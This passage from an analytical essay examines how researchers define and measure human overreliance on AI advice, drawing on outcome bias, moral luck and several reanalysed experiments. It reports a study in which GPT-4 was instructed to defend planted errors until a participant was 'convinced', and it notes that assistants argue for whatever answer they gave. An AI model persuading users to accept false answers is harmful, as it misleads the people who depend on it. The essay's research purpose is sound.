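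*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery experiment with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The bias was larger than in the original experiment, and it appeared even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Baron and Hershey found that outcomes also affect how people judge a refusal. Participants judged a man more favorably for taking a certain $200 instead of a gamble if they learned that the gamble would have lost. The usual definition of underreliance also depends on the outcome, because rejecting AI advice counts as a mistake only if the advice was correct.

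Researchers who count accepted errors may only want to know how many errors get through, so they aren't necessarily biased. The risk of bias arises when someone treats the count as a judgement of the user. A law firm reviewing how a lawyer used an assistant could reduce this risk by not telling the reviewer whether the citations were real.

### The debate about moral luck

Philosophers call the wider problem moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains it as a conflict between the "Control Principle" and ordinary practice. Under this principle, we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on things under their control. But suppose two drivers both forget to have their brakes checked, the brakes fail, and a child is in front of one of the cars. Most of us would blame the driver of that car more, although neither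 driver controlled where the child was.

The tenants in cases 2 and 4 are like the two drivers, though less is at stake. Anyone who accepts the Control Principle has a reason to prefer a definition that gives both tenants the same verdict. Strategy grading and the good-grounds definition both do this.

Thomas Nagel, one of the philosophers who started the modern debate about moral luck, argued that luck affects the circumstances people face and the kind of people they become, as well as the results of their actions. Luck therefore still affects verdicts under the good-grounds definition. A tenant may happen to have seen a good test of the assistant, or to have grown up with a parent who read every contract twice. Removing everything that depends on luck would leave almost nothing to judge, so a definition has to draw a line somewhere. Drawing it at what the person knew and did when accepting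 the answer seems reasonable to me.

Michael Zimmerman responds by separating what people are responsible for from how responsible they are. On his account, the driver who hits the child is responsible for more than the other driver but is no more blameworthy. Similarly, the tenant in case 4 is responsible for a mistaken notice and the tenant in case 2 is not, though they were equally careless. Researchers could then use the usual definition to count the mistakes that result from reliance and the good-grounds definition to assess how people relied, and they would have less to argue about if they didn't use the same word for both.

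### The best defence of judging by correctness

Supporters of the usual definition can also argue that correctness is good evidence about process when nobody can see the process. Suppose a firm employs equal numbers of people like Tom and Ruth, all using the old version of the assistant, and can't tell who checks. For every 1,000 questions, each Tom accepts 50 errors and each Ruth accepts 10. When the firm finds an accepted error, the odds are five to one that a Tom accepted it. The firm learns nothing about who checks from an accepted right answer, provided that checking never leads a Ruth to reject one.

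Some philosophers explain our reactions to the two drivers in the same way. A bad result makes us suspect that the person was careless, and we are often right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Kneer and Machery that support this. People who compared two stories differing only in their outcomes tended to blame both characters equally. People who read only one story blamed the character more if harm had followed, almost entirely because they thought the character was more negligent.

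Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. They write that if we know only how a decision turned out, it is reasonable to suspect at first that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. Outcomes are especially useful when people, like the lawyer who ticks boxes without opening the cases, have a reason to mislead their evaluators.

Psychologists have disagreed about how far this reasoning goes. In 1992, Hershey and Baron argued that some studies had failed to show that judging decisions by their outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes, a bad outcome must come from a bad decision. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad, but it can be a sound reason to suspect it. The firm's five-to-one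 odds illustrate this, since carelessness makes people more likely to accept an error, and an accepted error is therefore evidence of carelessness.

The inference works only if checking would have helped. If the error came from a hidden amendment, each Ruth would have been as likely to accept it as each Tom, and the odds would be even. For every accepted error, the firm should therefore ask whether a sensible check would have caught it. Judging by correctness is most defensible when such a check would usually have caught the error.

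Under this defence, correctness is evidence of whether someone overrelied, but not part of what overreliance means. That evidence may be enough for a hospital that only wants to protect its patients.

### What nobody knows, and when

In the most common kind of uncertainty, the user doesn't know the answer but someone else does, or could look it up. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knows, what only the evaluator knows, and what both know. In an experiment on AI advice, only the evaluator knows the right answer, so the usual definition and RSR can fault users based on information they had no way of knowing.

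The good-grounds definition can have the opposite problem, because only Tom knows whether he had heard about the new version. Baron and Hershey avoided this by telling participants everything the doctor knew. Someone judging a real conversation with an assistant rarely has that much information about what the user knew.

In other cases, nobody can know the answer yet. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord will agree to end the lease early, and the landlord hasn't thought about it. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone will reoffend, where even a perfect analysis of the available facts leaves some uncertainty. These cases differ from case 3, where the notice period was already settled and the landlord could have looked it up.

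If the assistant tells a tenant that the landlord will agree to a request and the landlord refuses, the answer was wrong, so by the usual definition the tenant who accepted it overrelied. If the assistant says there is a 70% chance, one refusal doesn't make it wrong, because about three in ten such forecasts should fail. A researcher would need many forecasts to find out whether the assistant's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. To apply the result-based definition, the researcher also has to wait for the landlord's decision, and possibly for whatever the tenant does next.

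Under the good-grounds definition, reliance can be judged before the outcome is known, and the judgment can take into account how much the tenant staked on the answer. Asking the landlord because of a 70% forecast that he or she will agree is sensible. Signing a lease on another flat first, and risking two rents, may well be overreliance even if the landlord then agrees. A record of whether the tenant accepted the forecast would not show this difference, since the tenant accepts it in both cases.

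An output can also be partly right, and then the difficulty may remain even when everyone knows all the facts. Raees and Papangelis mention work in which Morrison and colleagues grade an AI's answer and its explanation separately, since either can be wrong without the other. Suppose the assistant tells a tenant, "Your lease requires 60 days' notice, because the law sets 60 days for every lease." The lease does say 60 days, but there is no such law. The tenant reads the clause, gives 60 days' notice and leaves on time. Two years later, the tenant relies on the supposed law when leaving another flat, where the lease requires 90 days.

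In the first exchange, the tenant accepted a right answer and a wrong reason, so under the usual definition only accepting the reason was overreliance. The good-grounds definition leads to the same conclusion, because reading the clause supported the number but not the claim about the law. The exchange looked fine for two years when judged by its result. Judging it by strategy requires deciding whether to compare the assistant and the tenant on notice periods or on the law.

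For longer writing, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much a user's draft differs from the final text. This can show how much of an assistant's writing someone kept, but not whether they kept too much. If an assistant drafts a tenant's 200-word notice and says it is being given by email, but the lease requires a signed letter, the tenant can fix the only serious mistake by changing a few words. Another tenant might rewrite half the notice to sound friendlier and leave the mistake in. The second tenant kept much less of the assistant's text but relied on the part that was wrong.

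## Do measures of process and of correctness agree in experiments?

Few experiments record both what people did with an AI system's answers and whether those answers were right. In the experiment that allows the most direct comparison, measures of process and of correctness disagree about nearly half of the answers people accepted.

### Mouse clicks and planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 77 people worked with GPT-4 on 15-minute tasks while a browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers had instructed the model to make particular mistakes and defend them if anyone objected.

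| Task | Planted mistakes | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert | A doctored ranking | How much worse the participant did with the model than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that appear in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that appear in the plan |

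In the moon version of the ranking task, experts put a box of matches last, but the doctored ranking put it third.

The scores don't all follow the same definition. The summary and trip tasks use the usual one, counting the errors people accepted. The ranking task compares what each person achieved with and without the AI, which is closer to the repaired result-based definition. Counting errors also rewards brevity, because a participant who writes a very short summary may leave out most of the planted mistakes without noticing any.

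The researchers cut each log into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They then looked at which groups came from people with high or low overreliance scores, and described five patterns. In trip planning, high scorers pasted text, often whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, while low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, some high scorers went back to the model for every item, while low scorers tended to read its answer once and then rank the items themselves. Low scorers also made finer edits to their summaries and often read the task before doing anything else.

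The strength of these links is hard to judge because the findings mostly describe what typical members of each group did. The software found 154 groups, and the researchers kept 54. Only 18 of those had significantly high or low overreliance scores. The researchers acknowledge that they have too little data to predict overreliance from behaviour.

The measure of process depends on the errors, which is a bigger problem for comparing definitions. The researchers labeled every stretch of a log with its participant's score for the whole task, and they kept a group of stretches only if its scores predicted the scores of new stretches that the software assigned to it. They drew the five patterns from groups with high or low scores. A careless habit that was equally common among people who kept many errors and people who kept few would not have become a pattern. This selection suits the researchers'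 goal of letting software warn people before they make a mistake. But because they chose signs of process that agreed with correctness, the study can't test whether the two agree. For a fair test, someone who hasn't seen the scores would need to rate how carefully each participant worked.

One of the five patterns hints at a disagreement between measures of process and of correctness. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed, deleted and retyped questions to the model. One of their questions was "But there is no air on the moon?" These participants had high overreliance scores, although they look more careful than someone who copied the ranking straight away. One participant described arguing with the model and wrote that "it convinced me."

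The researchers suggest that these people sensed a problem but failed to consult outside sources. That criticism seems unfair, because the ranking task didn't allow outside sources. Still, asking the same system again is a poor check when it will produce arguments for whatever answer it gave. For example, asking an assistant whether it is sure about a notice period doesn't show a tenant what the lease says.

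### Opening a source

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether participants made a check separately from whether the answer was right. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, they saw a response from "Theta", supposedly a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared these responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so nobody had a conversation with the model.

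Theta was right on half the questions, though participants didn't know this. Half the responses included an explanation, and half included links to three sources. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet themselves, so opening a link was the main way to check an answer.

Each participant saw four responses with sources, which makes 1,232 in total. Participants ended up with Theta's answer in 919 of them. The published rates are detailed enough to work out how many of those answers were right and how many participants accepted after opening a source:

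| Accepted answers | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Opened a source** | 134 | 97 |
| **Opened no source** | 338 | 350 |

These correspond roughly to the four lease cases, with a web page in place of the lease. The usual definition counts the 447 accepted wrong answers as overreliance. A definition that requires a check of each answer counts the 688 that participants accepted without opening a source. The two definitions overlap on 350 answers and differ on 435, or 47% of all accepted answers.

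That figure is only a rough estimate of how often people lacked good grounds. Some participants who opened nothing may have known the answer or found a good reason in the explanation, and some who opened a source may barely have read it. But the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so prior knowledge probably explains few of the unchecked acceptances.

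The two counts would differ even more with a more accurate assistant. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, then out of every 1,000 answers with sources, they would have accepted about 36 wrong ones and about 550 without opening a source. Only about 28 answers would be in both counts.

Checking sources was associated with fewer errors, but the difference was smaller than one might expect given that the sources were generally accurate. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source accepted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to check, so part of this difference may come from the kind of people who check. They also showed no sign of knowing when a check was needed, opening a source for 27% of Theta's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. Most participants, 189 out of 308, never opened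 a source.

Participants could catch some errors by reading carefully, without checking a source, because three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Some evidently noticed the contradictions as they read, which a log of clicks would not record.

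Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT freely. The participants checked sources in 30 cases, but in four of these they still gave a wrong answer from ChatGPT. In another four cases, they avoided a wrong answer without any sources, for example by asking ChatGPT about the same fact repeatedly. In the ranking task, participants who questioned the model were much less likely to succeed, because the researchers had told it to stand by its mistakes. Whether questioning an assistant is a useful check can therefore depend on the assistant.

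### When following more often raises the score

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the score for appropriate reliance rose with no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. The 240 participants decided whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw verdicts that GPT-5.1 had produced in advance and did not converse with the model. Everyone saw an overall verdict on each car. Some also saw separate verdicts based on its photographs and its specifications, and some saw written explanations.

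Three car experts decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars. The researchers scored appropriate reliance only by whether the participant's final decision was right.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts added | Explanation added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 68% | 72% | 72% | 77% |
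| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| Followed all advice | 65% | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| **Final decision right** | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was barely statistically significant. But explanations also made people follow wrong advice slightly more often.

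Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain how a score can rise without better judgement. Suppose an AI is right on seven out of ten yes-or-no questions, and a person can't tell which seven. If the person follows it every time, they get seven right. If they reject it every time, they get three right. If they follow it on seven questions chosen at random, they can expect to get 5.8 right. In general, for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong:

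expected score = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × f

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy and *f* is the share of its advice that the person follows. When the AI is right more than half the time, 2a − 1 is positive, so following it more often raises the score even if the person has learned nothing about when to follow it.

In the car study, *a* is 0.75, so following the advice four percentage points more often should add two points to the score. Explanations increased following by about four points, both with and without the separate verdicts. The expected two points account for nearly all of the 2.1-point gain and just over half of the 3.8-point gain. The rest of the larger gain could come from better judgement or from chance.

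The separate verdicts provide an even clearer example. The researchers had arranged for the overall verdict to be right 75% of the time whether or not the photographs and specifications led to the same conclusion, so agreement between them didn't make the advice more likely to be right. When participants could see that the two agreed, they followed right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overruled wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Their score on these cars rose by 3.8 points. By the good-grounds definition, this is hardly an improvement, since participants seem to have trusted the advice more because of a clue that had no bearing on whether it was right. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts for each car, so the study has no direct measure of process.

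The score also hides large differences in how people rely on the AI because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, opposite changes in behaviour can produce the same accuracy. With the AI that is right on seven out of ten questions, one person might follow only three answers, all of them right, and reject the rest. Another might follow nine answers and reject one that was right. Both finish with six right answers, but the first accepted none of the AI's errors and the second accepted all three.

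Schoeffer and colleagues didn't test language models, but their result is mathematical and applies to any yes-or-no advice, including Theta's. Theta was right half the time, so 2a − 1 is zero, and following it more often could not by itself raise anyone's score. The bottom row of the next table shows what the scores would have been if Theta had been right 95% of the time and participants had followed right and wrong answers at the same rates.

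| | Answer only | Explanation added | Sources added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| **Final answer right, with Theta right half the time** | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| **Final answer right, if Theta were right 95% of the time** | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 77.1% |

In the experiment, sources alone gave the best score. With the more accurate Theta, explanations alone would have beaten sources alone, although people who saw explanations accepted more wrong answers than any other group. A product team that looked only at final scores could therefore choose a different design depending on how often the AI in its test was wrong.

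People followed Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones when they saw only the answer, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer sounds more plausible. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to everyday questions.

### High agreement with little influence

Campagner and colleagues show that agreement with an AI can be a poor guide to what the AI contributes. In each of their four medical studies, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's output, and then gave a final diagnosis. None of the studies used a language model. Three used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance, and the X-ray study used an image classifier.

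| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Errors among those agreements | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| First decision changed | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| AI decision impact | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |

"AI decision impact" is the odds of an error before seeing the AI's advice divided by the odds afterwards. A value of 1 means the advice did not change the odds, and 2 means it halved them.

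The X-ray and MRI studies had almost the same rate of agreement, but the advice halved the odds of an error in one and barely changed them in the other. The MRI figures show why agreement is so uninformative. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing any advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Two people with those accuracies, answering independently, would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions because both are usually right. The observed rate was only slightly higher, at 71%.

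High agreement can also include many shared mistakes. In the ECG study, doctors and the AI agreed in 79% of cases, but the diagnosis they agreed on was wrong in more than a quarter of those cases.

The comparison between the four studies is less secure than a reader might expect from the total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, because most of the decisions came from the endoscopy study. The X-ray study had seven orthopaedists judging 12 images each, or 84 decisions, so its apparently large benefit could change considerably with more doctors. The participant numbers for the four studies also add up to 314, not 330. The argument about agreement doesn't depend on the X-ray result, though, because it follows from how often two accurate judges agree by chance.

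Campagner and colleagues also propose their own measure of appropriate reliance, which includes confidence. If the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the doctor becomes more confident. Endoscopy scored higher on this measure (0.51) than X-ray (0.46), although the advice improved X-ray decisions more. A doctor who is completely sure of a right diagnosis can't become more confident, so the measure counts that case against appropriate reliance even though nothing went wrong.

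### What one experiment would need to record

The clearest mismatch in these experiments is between whether people check an answer and whether they avoid an error. Final accuracy also doesn't match the ability to tell right advice from wrong, as in Guo and colleagues' reanalyses, and agreement with an AI doesn't match the AI's effect on decisions. Even two measures based on correctness can disagree, as relative self-reliance and discrimination largely did in Bo and colleagues' experiment. The evidence about how much work people hand over to AI is weaker, because the Offloading Score's correlation with understanding was too small to distinguish from zero.

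None of these studies recorded enough to apply every definition to the same people. A study could do so if it recorded both people's answers and how they reached them. For example, suppose 308 participants each ask an assistant eight questions about leases that they can open themselves, and lose part of their payment whenever a mistake would have cost a tenant rent.

Measuring relative self-reliance requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, but in one experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who had to answer first followed the AI less often and were less accurate. Researchers could therefore ask only a random half of participants for a first answer and check whether the two halves behave differently.

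A separate group should answer the same questions by reading the leases without an assistant. Their accuracy would show whether the assistant was expected to do better than a person who reads the clause, which strategy grading requires. Their payments would show what participants, as a group, could have expected to earn without the assistant, which the repaired result-based definition requires. If the researchers also care about learning, they would need to retest everyone later without the assistant.

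To judge whether participants had good grounds, the researchers would have to log which clauses participants opened and what they knew about the assistant's track record. They could ask participants afterwards why they accepted each answer. The people rating these reasons shouldn't know which answers were right, because that knowledge could cause outcome bias and would give the ratings the same weakness as the five patterns of clicks and pastes. Some wrong answers should be detectable by reading the clause, and others should depend on a missing amendment, so that the researchers can tell careful but unlucky participants from careless ones.

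The hardest choice is how often the assistant should be wrong. If it is wrong half the time, the researchers get 1,232 wrong answers, but they will underestimate how much participants' scores can rise just from following a good assistant more often. If it is right 95% of the time, the study is closer to ordinary use but produces only about 123 wrong answers, only some of which participants will accept. The researchers could run both versions, with most of the participants in the second. If a reminder to open the lease reduced overreliance in one version but not the other, they would know that its apparent success depended on the assistant's accuracy.
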